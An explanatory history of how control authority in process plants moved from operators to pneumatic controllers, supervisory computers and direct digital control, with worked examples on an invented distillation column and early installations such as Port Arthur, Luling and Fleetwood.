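# How control authority moved from operators to software in the process industries

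## How a plant is controlled, and what control authority consists of

The process industries make their products by heating, mixing, reacting and separating materials, mostly inside closed vessels and pipes. They include oil refineries, chemical works, paper mills and blast furnaces. Some plants, such as those that make glue and medicines, work in batches, while the largest run for months without a break. Running a plant means deciding settings, such as how hot a reactor should be or how fast a liquid should flow. Control authority is the power to decide these settings, which includes choosing an action, carrying it out, limiting it and vetoing it. Until about the 1920s, people held nearly all of this authority. Instruments then took over operating the valves, and since the late 1950s companies have handed further decisions to software, one step at a time.

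Refineries divide the operators on shift into board operators, who work at control room screens, and outside operators, who walk the plant. O*NET OnLine's *Petroleum Pump System Operators, Refinery Operators, and Gaugers*, a page in the US Labor Department's database of occupations, lists both job titles. Another page, *Chemical Plant and System Operators*, ranks that job's tasks by importance. Watching instruments and listening for warning signals comes first, and regulating or shutting down equipment in an emergency comes second. Changing the control settings ranks slightly lower. Of the workers who answered, 67% called the job highly automated, and 56% thought that a mistake they could not easily correct would usually be extremely serious. The answers fit a job in which equipment makes most of the adjustments and people monitor it.

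### One control loop

Control loops make most of the adjustments in a plant. A control loop is a measurement, a controller and a valve (or another actuator, such as a pump drive) that together hold one variable near a target, called the setpoint. A single plant may have thousands of these loops (Skogestad, 2004, *Control structure design for complete chemical plants*).

An invented distillation column, with illustrative figures, shows how a loop works. A distillation column is a tall vessel that separates a liquid mixture by boiling. Steam heats the bottom, the lighter component boils off and rises, the heavier one runs down, and the two streams meet on a stack of perforated trays. A tray is hotter when it holds more of the heavy component, so an operator who wants a steady product tries to hold one tray at a steady temperature. Skogestad uses tray temperature as an example of a variable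 that drifts unless something controls it. In this column, a flow loop on the steam line has a setpoint of 10 tonnes per hour, and the operator raises or lowers that setpoint to keep the tray at the desired temperature.

The flow loop itself follows the sequence that Smith, in *Digital Control of Industrial Processes* (1970), laid out for readers from outside the industry. A sensor measures the steam flow. The controller subtracts the measurement from the setpoint, which gives the error, and a formula known as the control law turns the error into a valve position. An actuator moves the valve, the flow changes, and the sensor measures again. The standard control law has three terms (proportional, integral and derivative, hence "PID"), but well over three-quarters of applications in Smith's day used only the first two. With those two it reads:

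valve position = K × (error + accumulated error ÷ T) + starting position

K, the gain, determines how hard the controller reacts. T, the integral time, determines how quickly it works off an error that persists.

Suppose the column's steam valve is half open at a flow of 10 tonnes per hour, and each further percentage point of opening adds 0.2. Pressure in the steam main rises and the flow climbs to 10.5. If K is 4 percentage points of valve opening per tonne per hour, the proportional term alone would close the valve by about 1.1 points and leave the flow at roughly 10.28. It cannot remove the whole error, because it corrects only while some error remains. The term based on accumulated error keeps closing the valve until the flow is back at the setpoint of 10, with the valve 47.5% open, and the operator may never notice the disturbance.

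### Controllers before computers

None of this requires a computer. As Skogestad recounts in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (2023), the first large continuous plants had one operator for each valve, which soon became impractical. On–off controllers came next, but they made the process oscillate. During the 1920s plants turned to proportional controllers, which left the lingering error of the example above, so somebody still had to correct the starting position by hand. The integral term made this correction automatically, so engineers called it "automatic reset". Foxboro introduced the first standard controller with an integral term in about 1934–35, and Taylor Instrument introduced a general-purpose three-term model in 1939.

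These controllers were pneumatic, which means that air pressure carried the signals and moved the valves. According to Smith, plants used only pneumatic controllers until around the late 1950s because they were far more reliable than vacuum-tube electronics and safer near explosive gases. Instruments had therefore taken over the valves from operators long before computers arrived. The first decision computers took over was the choice of setpoint.

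Even before computers, one controller could supply the setpoint of another. This arrangement, called cascade control, came into wide use in the 1930s. Computers took over the setpoint at the top of such a chain, which a person had chosen until then.

A control hierarchy always has a setpoint at the top. Skogestad's lecture slides *Supervisory control* (2023) explain this using degrees of freedom, the quantities that someone remains free to choose. Closing a loop does not reduce their number, because the setpoint replaces the valve position as the free quantity. The column's flow controller adjusts the valve for the operator, but someone must still choose the setpoint of 10. The handover to software could go on for so long because each loop that engineers closed left a slower and broader decision above it, which they could later automate in turn.

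### Manual, automatic and cascade

The mode of the loop determines who or what chooses the setpoint and the valve opening. In manual, the operator sets the valve opening directly and the controller's formula has no effect. In automatic, the operator enters a setpoint and the controller adjusts the valve. In cascade, the setpoint comes from another controller. On the column, a temperature controller would read the tray temperature and adjust the steam setpoint, and the operator would choose only the temperature. Chains can be longer. In Skogestad's distillation example, a composition controller sends a setpoint to a temperature controller, which sends one to a flow controller, which moves the valve.

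Modern equipment adds two modes for an outside computer. The table is based on Endress+Hauser's *ControlCare Application Designer* (2010), a manual for control software that can run inside the field instruments.

| Mode | Source of the setpoint | Source of the valve signal |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Operator (no effect on the valve) | Operator |
| Automatic | Operator | Controller |
| Cascade | Another controller | Controller |
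| Remote cascade | Outside computer | Controller |
| Remote output | Stays at its last value | Outside computer |

The modes are ranked by priority, with the two remote modes lowest. If the outside computer sends no new value within a set time, the loop switches to a mode that does not need the computer. Engineers choose that mode in advance, and also whether the loop returns to computer control automatically once communication resumes or stays in the fallback mode until a person switches it back.

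Manual mode outranks automatic, cascade and both remote modes, but Endress+Hauser places "local override" above it. In local override, a signal from elsewhere in the system can fix the output. Even in manual, the software may limit the value that an operator enters. Engineers also assign the right to change modes. In Rockwell Automation's *Operating Modes* documentation, a program sets a loop to manual, automatic or cascade under "program control", while the operator does so from a screen under "operator control".

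### Five separable powers

A loop's mode determines who picks the setpoint and who moves the valve. Control authority includes more than that, and it is useful to split it into five powers: recommending a setting, acting (putting a setting into effect), setting the limits within which others may act, vetoing an action, and acting in an emergency. The industry has no standard list of these powers, but plants routinely give them to different parties, as one night on the column will show.

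A process engineer has left a note recommending 9.8 tonnes of steam per hour, which ought to be enough. The recommendation changes nothing by itself. The operator sees that the tray is already a little cool and vetoes the change, leaving the setpoint at 10. Later the feed turns colder, and the operator acts by raising the setpoint to 10.4. An entry of 13 would have had no effect, because the engineers who configured the loop allowed only values from 8 to 12. If the pressure in the column had passed its safety limit, a shutdown system would have cut off the steam automatically.

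Suppose the operator now switches the steam loop to cascade. From then on, the temperature controller adjusts the steam setpoint. The operator can still veto its actions by returning the loop to automatic with one keystroke, and the engineers' limits and the shutdown system are unchanged. Calling the column "automated" would therefore identify the holder of only one of the five powers.

These powers can be held separately, but they depend on one another. Setting narrow limits can in effect determine the action, since an operator who may only choose a value between 9.9 and 10.1 has little to decide. Several parties can often take emergency action. The operators in O*NET OnLine's description regulate or shut down equipment "as directed by supervisory personnel", so a supervisor, an operator and a shutdown system may all be able to stop the same unit. An account of control authority must also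 specify what each party acts on. The operator acts on the steam setpoint while the flow controller acts on the valve, and a computer could replace either one without changing the other.

### The layers of a modern plant

Plants arrange these decisions in layers, and each layer passes targets to the one below. The time scales below come from Skogestad (2004), and the last column follows *Supervisory control*.

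| Layer | What it decides | Time scale | Who or what does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve loops | Valve positions | Seconds | PID controllers |
| Multivariable control | Setpoints of the valve loops | Minutes | Operator, linked simple controllers, or model predictive control |
| Economic optimisation of a unit | Targets for the layer below | Hours | Operator or optimising software |
| Site-wide optimisation | Targets for each unit | Days | Process engineer |
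| Scheduling | What to make, and when | Weeks | Manager |

Model predictive control is software that uses a model to predict the plant's response and moves several setpoints together within stated limits. *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) describes nearly the same hierarchy, with layers that run every second, minute, hour and day. *Understand Advanced Process Control* (2016), from the American chemical engineers' society AIChE, counts the sensors and valves as a separate tier but keeps the same order.

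The gaps between the time scales are deliberate. An upper layer is designed as if a new setpoint takes effect almost at once, which is true only if the layer below settles well before the next change arrives. Skogestad's rule of thumb is that each layer should be at least 4 times slower than the one beneath it, and preferably 10 times. Speed here is measured by the time constant, which is the time a simple loop needs to cover 63% of the distance to a new setpoint. After four time constants the loop has covered 98%, which is close enough to settled for the layer above.

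A second argument leads to the same number. For two simple loops, one inside the other, with time constants τ₁ (outer) and τ₂ (inner), the combined behaviour depends on the roots of

τ₁τ₂s² + τ₁s + 1 = 0

and the loops avoid oscillation only if the roots are real, which requires τ₁ ≥ 4τ₂. At a ratio of about 3 or less the two loops start to disturb each other. If the column's flow loop has a time constant of 10 seconds, the temperature controller above it should therefore have one of at least 40 seconds, and better 100. The delay accumulates with height. In a cascade of four controllers, each ten times slower than the next one down, the slowest has a time constant of 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours.

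The frequency of control actions also limits which powers a person can hold in practice. An operator cannot approve every movement of a valve that moves every second, so the operator's authority over a valve loop consists of control over its setpoint, its limits and the switch to manual. When a target changes only once an hour, the operator has time to read a recommendation and turn it down.

Few plants have software in every layer. Skogestad writes that industry usually has no optimisation layer and that decisions above the valve loops are often manual. Model predictive control is common in refining and petrochemicals, but *Supervisory control* states that it is much rarer elsewhere than people expected around 1990 and that manual control is still common. The layered design works well without software in every layer, since a setpoint can come from a person as easily as from a program. In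 the same slides, the first objective of the lowest layer is to allow manual operation.

Safety shutdown is separate from the stack, and Qin and Badgwell leave it out of their diagram. It has its own sensors, logic and valves, and takes no targets from any layer. It changes the plant's settings only when a measurement passes a limit, typically within seconds, rather than at regular intervals. On the column, it would close a separate valve in the steam line regardless of any setpoint from the operator or the temperature controller.

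## Computers that advised operators and then changed setpoints

The first computers in process plants left the choice of every setpoint with the operator. They grew out of data loggers, machines that scanned a plant's instruments and typed the readings on a log sheet. Bennett (2002), in *Control and the Digital Computer*, explains that instrument companies turned to digital equipment because recorders and displays became costly as plants added instruments. The companies wanted better records and did not at first intend to use the equipment for control. The first computer in an industrial plant, which started operating at a Louisiana power company in September 1958, was also used for monitoring.

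### From records to advice

An operator guide is a recommendation that a computer prints or displays and that an operator may or may not follow. Freilich (1960), in *Nine Process Control Computers*, outlines how a plant could produce such guides with a data logger and a large central computer that had no connection to the process. The logger would record the state of the unit, and the central computer would later process the record and send a set of operating guides to the control room. Of the five powers that make up control authority, the computer would have only the power to recommend.

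*The development of computer control in the continuous process industries* (Williams, 1966) gives three reasons why early machines only logged data and advised operators: small memories, low speed and poor reliability. One early owner of a UNIVAC, a commercial vacuum-tube computer, reported that it was available 81% of the time, and Bennett notes that people considered this very high in the early 1950s. Refinery operators could manage without advice for a few hours, as they had before, but they could not let setpoints depend on a machine that was out of order a fifth of the time. *Computers in Process Industry Control* (Gunning, 1958) set three conditions for putting a computer in the control loop: proof of sufficient reliability, adequate mathematical models and satisfactory ways of collecting data.

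Most of the machines in Freilich's comparison could follow changes no faster than 5 to 10 cycles per second, and they had to share that capacity among many inputs. Phister and Grabbe (1957), in *Fitting the Digital Computer Into Process Control*, point out that speed matters less when the computer adjusts the setpoint of a conventional controller than when it moves the valves itself, because the controller handles the fast disturbances.

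By the end of the decade smaller and more reliable machines were on sale, and their makers argued that advice was not enough. Phister (1959) made this case in *How To Plan Computer Control*. He was director of engineering at Thompson-Ramo-Wooldridge Products, which sold control computers. The best setpoints depend on conditions that operators cannot change, such as the raw material, the weather, the state of the equipment and market prices. In many processes a few of these change several times a day, and sometimes every hour or minute, so a guide that a distant computer calculated in the morning may be wrong by the afternoon. The computer could instead print a table covering every combination of conditions, but Phister thought this would usually be too cumbersome to use. Five conditions with four levels each would need 1,024 rows.

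Strycker (1964), in *Use And Application Of Control Systems Via A Digital Computer*, also held that the computer must recalculate at least as often as disturbances occur. Strycker, who worked for IBM, another vendor, argued that a typical operator faced 50 or more automatic controllers, each acting independently, and could not calculate how changing one setpoint would affect the rest. The paper added that operators kept a cautious margin from the plant's limits, which cost money.

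Phister's objection applies to a computer with no connection to the plant. A connected computer that prints new advice every few minutes avoids that objection, but carrying out the advice by hand is a lot of work. If a recommendation arrives every eight minutes, an operator has 60 to read and enter in an eight-hour shift, and each may involve several setpoints. Checking them all leaves little time for anything else, and an operator who enters them unchecked is no longer exercising much judgement.

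### One cycle as advice and as action

In supervisory control, a computer changes the setpoints of separate controllers, which go on working if the computer stops. The distillation column shows what this adds to a guide. Suppose an analyser on the feed line measures x, the share of the lighter and more valuable component, and engineers have fitted an equation to past records. With s for the steam flow in tonnes per hour, the invented equation is:

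profit in dollars per hour = (300x − 20)s − 5s²

More steam boils off more product but costs $20 per tonne. The last term accounts for each extra tonne of steam recovering less product than the one before. Profit peaks at s = (300x − 20) ÷ 10. When x is 0.40, the best flow is the familiar 10 tonnes per hour.

One afternoon x rises to 0.44. The computer reads the analyser, solves the equation and gets 11.2. It then checks this against the capacity of the condenser, which turns the vapour from the top of the column back into liquid. The condenser can handle only the vapour that 11 tonnes of steam produce, so the computer limits the setpoint to 11. The change would raise profit by $7 per hour, from $620 to $627.

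When the computer only advises, the cycle ends with a typed line recommending 11. The operator may be busy with another unit or doubt the analyser. A cautious operator might go only to 10.5 to stay clear of the condenser's limit, gaining $4.75 of the $7. If x has dropped back to 0.40 by the time anyone acts, following the recommendation loses $5 per hour.

Under supervisory control, the computer sends the new setpoint, 11, to the flow controller, which opens the steam valve from 50% to 55% and continues to correct for changes in steam pressure. A few minutes later the computer reads the analyser again. The equation, the constraint and the answer are the same as in the advisory version, but the setpoint now changes if the operator does nothing. An operator who disagrees has to notice the change and take back control of the loop.

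Operators could see when a computer changed a setpoint. *We've Heard of ROLMs; But What the Heck is a Dual-ROLM?* (2011), a recollection of computing work at a paper company, describes mills where an IBM 1800 computer supervised analogue controllers mounted in the control room panels. On first entering such a room, the writer was "a bit spooked" to see the controllers' knobs turning by themselves as the computer changed the setpoints.

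### What the computer had to solve

Real units needed more than one equation. Phister and Grabbe worked through an idealised reactor in which a catalyst turns part of the feed into product. The computer chooses two flows, the feed F and the catalyst G, to maximise

profit = F·x·c·(Vp − Vu) − F·(Vr − Vu) − G·Vc − fixed costs

Here x is the share of the feed that can react, and c, the conversion, is the fraction of that share that does. Vp, Vu and Vr are the values of the product, the unconverted leftovers and the raw material, and Vc is the value the catalyst loses in use. More feed gives more material to sell but lowers conversion, while more catalyst raises conversion but costs money. The computer finds the point where a small change in either flow no longer increases profit.

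The plant may not be able to run at the most profitable point. The equipment that separates the catalyst from the product limits the total flow, the catalyst flow has its own maximum, and there may not be enough feed. In this example, the best permitted point then lies on one of the limits, so the computer finds the highest profit along each limit and picks the best. These kinds of constraints define what a supervisory computer may do, and engineers write them into the program beforehand.

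The equation for conversion came from past records, and Phister and Grabbe expected it to drift from day to day for reasons nobody could identify. Their program therefore updates the equation every half hour. It stores the average flows and the resulting conversion, allowing for the 45 minutes that material takes to travel from the reactor's inlet to the final product stream. It then refits the equation's three constants to the latest 20 records, which cover 10 hours.

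This works poorly when control is good. If the flows have hardly moved for 10 hours, the 20 points are clustered together and almost any curve fits them. Phister and Grabbe suggest that the computer could occasionally disturb the process on purpose, though this would reduce profit somewhat, but they think it would probably be better to give weight to the earlier constants as well.

Maximising profit from minute to minute is correct only when the present operation does not affect the future, an assumption Phister and Grabbe made for their reactor. A patent from the period, *Process and control apparatus for improving operating efficiency*, notes that using up a catalyst very quickly can look like the most profitable choice at a given instant, so the calculation has to cover a typical operating period. A supervisory computer optimises whatever objective its engineers specified, and a mistake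 in that objective is harder for an operator to spot than a stuck valve.

### Port Arthur and Luling

Bennett dates the first industrial control system based on a digital computer to March 1959, at Texaco's refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. The system controlled a catalytic polymerisation unit, which uses a catalyst to join small hydrocarbon molecules into larger ones. Ramo-Wooldridge, an engineering company that worked on the US Air Force's ballistic missiles and wanted civilian customers, started the project with Texaco in 1956 and supplied the computer, its RW-300.

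The computer took in 103 measurements. *Pioneering work in the field of computer process control* (Stout and Williams, 1995), as quoted by Carlos on a mailing list about old computers, lists 26 flow rates, 72 temperatures, two pressures and three analyses of propylene, with a magnetic drum of 8,000 words as the memory. Of the 14 outputs, nine changed the setpoints of analogue controllers and five drove the reactor's feed valves directly. The plant that opened the era of supervisory control therefore already used some direct digital control, in which the computer replaces the separate controllers.

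Bennett does not record how the operators' work changed, though they would have kept control of any loop outside the 14 outputs. Two months before the start-up, Phister, whose company was the successor to Ramo-Wooldridge, had published the company's general practice. Under that practice, at least one operator was always to be available to supervise the computer. Operators could change what it logged and its alarm limits, and they took over the process when it failed. The Computer History Museum's *Texaco refinery, Port Arthur, Texas* mentions that Texaco gained higher operating efficiency and spent less on replacement catalyst, but gives no figures.

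Monsanto's ammonia plant at Luling, Louisiana, shows more clearly what changed in daily operation. Laspe (1963) describes it in *On Stream Computers*, drawing on a 1960 article by Eisenhardt and Williams. The plant made hydrogen from natural gas and steam, added nitrogen from the air, compressed the mixture to 5,500 pounds per square inch and converted it to ammonia. Gas engines drove the compressors, which were the bottleneck. Their capacity varied with the air temperature and their mechanical condition, so the plant's maximum output varied too. The computer calculated how much gas the compressors could take at any given moment and set the many flow controllers upstream to deliver it at a hydrogen-to-nitrogen ratio of about 3 to 1.

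Before the computer, operators made small setpoint changes to hold temperatures and gas composition, and larger changes in throughput "only several times a shift" at best. The computer adjusted throughput every eight minutes. Eisenhardt and Williams reported that controllability improved noticeably at once, and that the log sheets showed steadier temperatures and compositions than even the best operator had achieved. This is good evidence that control became smoother, but weak evidence of how much money that was worth. Laspe, who worked for the computer's manufacturer, said the predicted profits had materialised, but he could confirm this only "in a qualitative way" because Monsanto treated the figures as confidential.

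Other companies followed quickly. Laspe's list of installations and orders includes an American Oil crude distillation unit at Whiting, Indiana, a B.F. Goodrich plant in Kentucky making vinyl chloride and acrylonitrile, and a Standard Oil of California catalytic cracking unit at El Segundo. He also cites three surveys. One counted 35 closed-loop installations running or due to start by early 1962, nearly half of them in chemicals or petroleum. Another, from September 1961, found 63 process control computers in use, 20 of them in those two industries. The third counted 159 sales by May 1962, including 43 in the same industries.

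The first of these numbers is for closed loops, the second for computers and the third for sales, so they do not form a growth curve. Laspe's list includes several machines that only logged data. According to Bennett, more than 1,000 digital computers were in use in industrial control by 1965.

### Evidence required for the handover

Phister's article describes a four-step plan that he said many process companies had adopted. The first step was a survey of two weeks to a month to find the process most likely to benefit. A computer control system cost $200,000 to $300,000, including engineering and changes to the instruments. Phister's rule of thumb was that a process could justify this cost if the value it added to its raw materials, multiplied by the largest percentage improvement expected, came to at least half the cost of the system. The investment would then pay for itself within two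 years.

For a $250,000 system, the improvement must be worth $125,000 a year. If the expected improvement is 5%, the process itself must add $2.5 million a year in value. The example column falls well short, because even if its feed stayed at the richer composition all year and the operator never adjusted the steam, the $7 per hour would total about $61,000. Phister and Grabbe were thinking of units with large flows of valuable material, where an hour away from the best settings might cost $100.

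A detailed study followed, lasting four to eight months and usually occupying two to six engineers full-time. Thompson-Ramo-Wooldridge did this free of charge for its customers, which gave it an interest in a favourable result. The team wrote the profit equation, listed the constraints and worked out how the product depended on everything that affected it. Theory alone was rarely enough because side reactions made its predictions inaccurate, but plant records were incomplete and imprecise. Phister argued that the equations need not be exact, because approximate ones in constant use would still do better than an operator who adjusted the plant from a limited, qualitative understanding.

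The study ended with a test on recorded data from a week to a month of typical operation. The engineers put the measurements into the equations and compared the calculated yield and quality with what the plant had produced. They then solved the equations for the settings the computer would have chosen, calculated the resulting yield, and expressed the improvement in dollars. The project went ahead only if this gain was larger than cheaper changes to the process could achieve and would repay the investment soon enough.

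The comparison with actual yields tests the equations. The dollar estimate is weaker evidence because the plant never ran at the settings the computer would have chosen. The yields at those settings come only from the same equations, which are likely to be least accurate where operators had seldom run the plant. If the equations wrongly predict a high profit at unfamiliar settings, the computer will also recommend those settings.

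The third step, installation, supplied some of the missing evidence. Before delivery, the engineers tested the whole program under simulated process conditions. In the plant, they connected the instruments to the computer's inputs and spent the first weeks checking wiring and readings. They then ran the full control program, altered so that it printed operating guides instead of changing the setpoints. For days or weeks, the operators examined the guides and made the adjustments needed, while the engineers fed in false signals to see how the program responded to emergencies. When operators and engineers were confident in the computer, they connected its outputs to the controllers one at a time and watched the result of each.

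Advice had become a trial period for closed-loop control. Operators could compare the program's choices with their own on a live plant before the program could act, and connecting it gradually limited the harm from any one mistake. The test was whether the people in the control room felt confident. Phister gives no number for how long the trial should last or how often the guides must prove right.

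The last step was to evaluate the system in operation, which Phister admitted was difficult. The improvements were small in percentage terms, and nobody could know what the plant would have earned without the computer. He suggested comparing the results with similar periods in earlier years. He also wanted someone completely familiar with the program to revise the equations as the plant changed.

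Much of the operators' authority went to process engineers. Under manual supervision, each shift had run the unit in its own way. When the computer was on, it applied the equations and constraints the engineers had chosen on every shift, and an operator who wanted a different policy had to persuade an engineer or switch the computer off. Phister noted with approval that a process engineer could come back after several months and find the plant operating exactly as planned.

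### When the computer stopped

The designers of supervisory control assumed that the computer would fail, and the separate controllers made such a failure tolerable. Phister specified auxiliary devices that would turn the computer off automatically under certain abnormal conditions and hold every setpoint at its current value if the computer was suddenly disconnected. The operator would then take over. In the modes described for the column, the steam loop would switch from remote cascade to automatic and keep its last setpoint.

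Phister and Grabbe write that when the computer fails, operation deteriorates to what it was before the computer was installed. The plant loses only the computer's improvement, provided the operators are as capable as they were before. Phister expected them to take over only "every couple of months or so", and concluded that they must be kept in training for conventional control and regularly drilled in taking over. He offered no data for this concern, but later evidence on lost skill supports it.

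Holding the last setpoint is safe when that setpoint was sound and the plant stays close to the conditions for which the computer chose it. Suppose the computer on the column stops just after raising the steam to 11 tonnes per hour. The flow controller holds the steam at that rate even if the pressure in the main changes. If the feed then returns to its usual composition, the only consequence is a loss of $5 per hour until the operator corrects the setpoint.

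Suppose that the cooling water to the condenser fails at about the same time. The flow controller, working correctly, maintains the steam, so the column keeps boiling at full rate with nowhere for the vapour to go. Luling had a hazard of this type. One of Monsanto's criteria for the computer was that it should cut the flow of raw materials "immediately and safely" to compensate for any loss of compression. If a compressor fails while the feed setpoints are frozen, gas keeps flowing towards machines that can no longer take it, and somebody, or some other equipment, has to reduce the flow.

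A held setpoint can also be wrong from the start. A computer that fails halfway through a cycle may have raised the feed to the column but not yet the steam, leaving the two settings mismatched. The fault that stopped the computer may also have corrupted its last output. Phister asked the installation engineers to consider small, hard-to-detect faults, such as the failure of a single resistor, as well as a complete loss of power, and to make sure that neither could create a hazard. At Port Arthur the computer also drove five valves directly. If one of these valves was frozen in position, its flow would drift with the pressure, because there would be no controller adjusting the valve as there is with a frozen setpoint.

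Some failures would not stop the computer. Phister and Grabbe wanted the program to check that each instrument reading was reasonable. If the reactive share of the feed was always between 40% and 60%, a reading outside that range should set off an alarm. So should three identical readings in a row, because a working analyser would almost never produce them. The operator had to watch for errors the checks missed, such as nonsense on the printer or an attempt to move a variable to an impossible value. A setpoint that was plausible but slightly wrong would have been much harder to catch than these conspicuous faults, particularly for an operator with no independent calculation to compare it with.

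### Rules and reasons

The people who designed and bought the systems also set the rules for using them. Phister and Grabbe required the designer to specify what the computer and the operator should do during start-up, shutdown, normal operation and emergencies. Operators were to have a prescribed response to each anticipated message, and general rules for overriding the computer on their own initiative. Phister added that the operators should help write these procedures. Neither article mentions a law or outside standard that a plant had to meet before connecting a computer to its controllers.

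The case for the handover was economic. In a 1957 address, *Use of Digital Control Systems in the Process Industries*, Phister said, "Unless they contribute substantially to profits, they will not be adopted." He expected profits from higher output, better quality and lower operating costs. Cutting staff was a minor consideration because process plants already employed few people relative to their output, and the computer would make decisions that no one was then making because they were too complex. He predicted that operators would have more time to improve the process.

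Safety was mainly a condition that the system had to meet. The first of Monsanto's 11 criteria for Luling was to keep gas flow at its maximum, and the next three concerned gas composition and efficiency. The sixth was to cut the feed if compression was lost, and the ninth was to detect instrument or computer failures and keep them from affecting the process. Phister expected better control to prevent some upsets that would otherwise shut a unit down, but he counted this as extra production.

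Much of the enthusiasm came from vendors. The textbook *Measurement and Control Basics* attributes computer control to computer and electronics companies looking for markets beyond the military, rather than to the process industries. Strycker's claim that benefits had exceeded the estimates "almost without exception" came from a company that sold the machines. Williams, formerly at Monsanto and by 1966 at Purdue University, judged the results of supervisory control to be small but positive. He blamed the narrow range within which plants could move. If an operator already kept a unit near its limits, the computer could improve little. In Williams's account, the major increase in applications came only with a new generation of cheap, reliable computers that could drive the valves directly.

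## Direct digital control and distributed control systems

In direct digital control (DDC), which Port Arthur used for five valves, the computer moved the valves itself. This removed the separate controllers that kept a plant running when a supervisory computer failed, so one computer failure could stop every loop at once.

The attraction of direct digital control was cost. A plant with 200 loops needed 200 analogue controllers, all doing nearly the same short calculation, but one fast computer could do that calculation for each loop in turn. Bennett adds that engineers could change a control scheme by changing code instead of rewiring analogue equipment.

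### One scan

Kloch and Schoeffler (1964), in *Direct digital control at the threshold*, describe a computer that a group at the Case Institute of Technology in Cleveland designed for this job alone. For every loop it stored a setpoint, the previous error, the allowable limits and the constants of the control law, and it read every measurement once a second. On the steam loop of the example column, one scan would go as follows:

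1. A scanner connects the flow measurement to a converter, which turns the electrical signal into a number.
2. Once the signal has settled, an interrupt makes the computer stop its other work and fetch the loop's stored data.
3. The computer checks the flow against its limits. If the flow is outside them, the computer sounds an alarm and returns control to the operator.
4. If the flow is within the limits, the computer subtracts it from the setpoint to get the error, and calculates a valve change from the present and previous errors.
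5. It stores the new error and the valve change, and goes back to sending signals to the valves until the next measurement is ready.

The computer stored each valve change as a number of pulses. Each pulse turned a stepping motor at the valve by one step and reduced the stored number by one, until the number reached zero. To run any motor at full speed, the computer had to service each output about 150 times a second.

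In step 3, the limits that engineers had entered in advance determined when the computer had to hand a loop to the operator. By then, the loop was already outside its normal range. Operators could also override the computer earlier from a manual station, where they could enter new setpoints and change the constants of the control law, though typed entries had lower priority than incoming measurements.

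Most loops needed less than one reading a second. After simulating DDC, several companies agreed on minimum intervals of 1 second for flows, 5 seconds for pressures and 10 seconds for temperatures. Shorter intervals generally improve control, as Smith notes, but they use more computing time, which limits the number of loops one machine can handle. A typical plant with 200 loops required about 150 readings a second, which Kloch and Schoeffler considered well within the state of the art.

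### The incremental rule

The calculation in step 4 is the earlier control law, rewritten for measurements that arrive at intervals. Let e_n be the error at the nth sample and T the time between samples (in the earlier formula, T was the integral time). The valve position m_n is then:

m_n = Kp·e_n + Ki·T·(e_1 + e_2 + … + e_n) + m_R

Kp is the gain, Ki is the gain divided by the integral time, and m_R is the valve's starting position. One sample earlier, the same formula gave:

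m_(n-1) = Kp·e_(n-1) + Ki·T·(e_1 + e_2 + … + e_(n-1)) + m_R

Subtracting the second line from the first removes m_R and every past error in the sum, leaving only the newest:

change = Kp(e_n − e_(n-1)) + Ki·T·e_n

Suppose Kp is 2, Ki·T is 0.5, and the error grows from 1.0 to 1.2 per cent of the instrument's range. The first term gives 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 and the second gives 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6, so the valve opens by 1.0 per cent of its travel.

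If the next error is 0.9, the terms are −0.6 and 0.45. The valve closes by 0.15 per cent even though the flow is still below its setpoint, because the error is shrinking quickly. If the error then stayed at 0.9, the first term would be zero and the second would open the valve by 0.45 per cent at every sample.

Smith's version has a third, derivative term. Kloch and Schoeffler left it out because simulations had shown that its digital form made the controller too sensitive to noise and to the rounding of measurements. Without it, the computer needed only two errors and two constants for each loop. The calculation was the same for every loop, so the Case machine did not have to be programmed for a particular plant.

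### Texas City and Fleetwood

Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), the British chemical company, began the first full direct digital control project in 1959 with the computer maker Ferranti. According to Bennett, public mention of this project in 1961 prompted engineers at Monsanto to investigate the idea quickly. Their trial started in March 1962, before ICI's, and lasted three months.

Monsanto ran the trial at its ethylene plant in Texas City, Texas, on a distillation column with ten loops for temperature, pressure and flow. No purpose-built DDC computer was available, so the engineers programmed an RW-300, the model already in use at Port Arthur, to act as one. It sampled all ten variables every second and applied a proportional-integral control rule. Kloch and Schoeffler report that every loop responded at least as well as under analogue control, and that most responded faster and more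 smoothly.

The improvement was traced to the tuning constants. On an analogue controller, turning one dial often altered the effect of another, and the components limited each dial's range. In the computer, the constants were separate numbers that engineers could set exactly. Part of the improvement therefore came from better tuning, which a plant could also have pursued on its existing controllers, though less conveniently.

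This trial led to an estimate that a DDC system with 200 loops would save $500 to $1,000 per loop in capital cost, or $100,000 to $200,000 in total. The trial gave direct evidence of good control, but only on one column, and the estimated saving was an extrapolation to a plant twenty times larger. Three months on ten loops was also too limited a test to establish how often a computer would fail or what a plant would have to buy to guard against failure.

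ICI's system, a more demanding test, went live in November 1962 at a plant in Fleetwood, Lancashire, that made soda ash, a raw material for glass. Its Ferranti computer read 224 measurements and controlled 98 loops. Engineers programmed it by pushing pegs into a board, one for each bit. Ferranti had developed the computer's design for the Bloodhound anti-aircraft missile, according to the Centre for Computing History's *Ferranti Argus 100*.

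Accounts differ on how long the Fleetwood system ran. Bennett gives three years, while the Science Museum Group's *Argus 200 process control computer* dates the installation to 1962–1969. A personal recollection on Our Computer Heritage describes it as an experimental system that ran for "a few years", until the plant closed. Even the shortest of these is far longer than the Texas City trial.

The Centre for Computing History calls Fleetwood a success, "although not without its problems", and reports that ICI then ordered six of Ferranti's smaller Argus 100 computers in October 1964. That order is the best evidence that ICI was satisfied. One of the computers controlled a new paraquat weedkiller plant in Widnes, which ICI had designed for computer control from the beginning. The raw materials were expensive enough for a 1% gain in efficiency to matter. The computer also printed the plant's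 operating conditions every five minutes, and ICI used these records to improve the program.

### Four hours a year

Companies interested in DDC agreed that the computer had to be at least as reliable as the controllers it replaced. Monsanto, Corning Glass and DuPont told a conference that they required 99.95 per cent availability, which allows about four hours of downtime a year. Smith attributes the figure to the first users' workshop on DDC and points out that the four hours included the time needed to find and repair a fault.

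Availability depends on both the frequency of failures and the length of repairs:

availability = time between failures ÷ (time between failures + repair time)

If a repair takes four hours, a computer must run for about 8,000 hours, or eleven months, between failures to meet the target. If technicians can finish in one hour, 2,000 hours is enough. Smith says the need for quick repair encouraged manufacturers to use plug-in modules and slowed the trend towards compact machines.

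In 1964 the target was still well out of reach. Kloch and Schoeffler thought the available computers would have to become ten times more reliable. IBM's FSQ-7 already averaged four hours' downtime a year, but it was an air defence computer that, according to Bennett, had a duplicated structure and cost $30 million.

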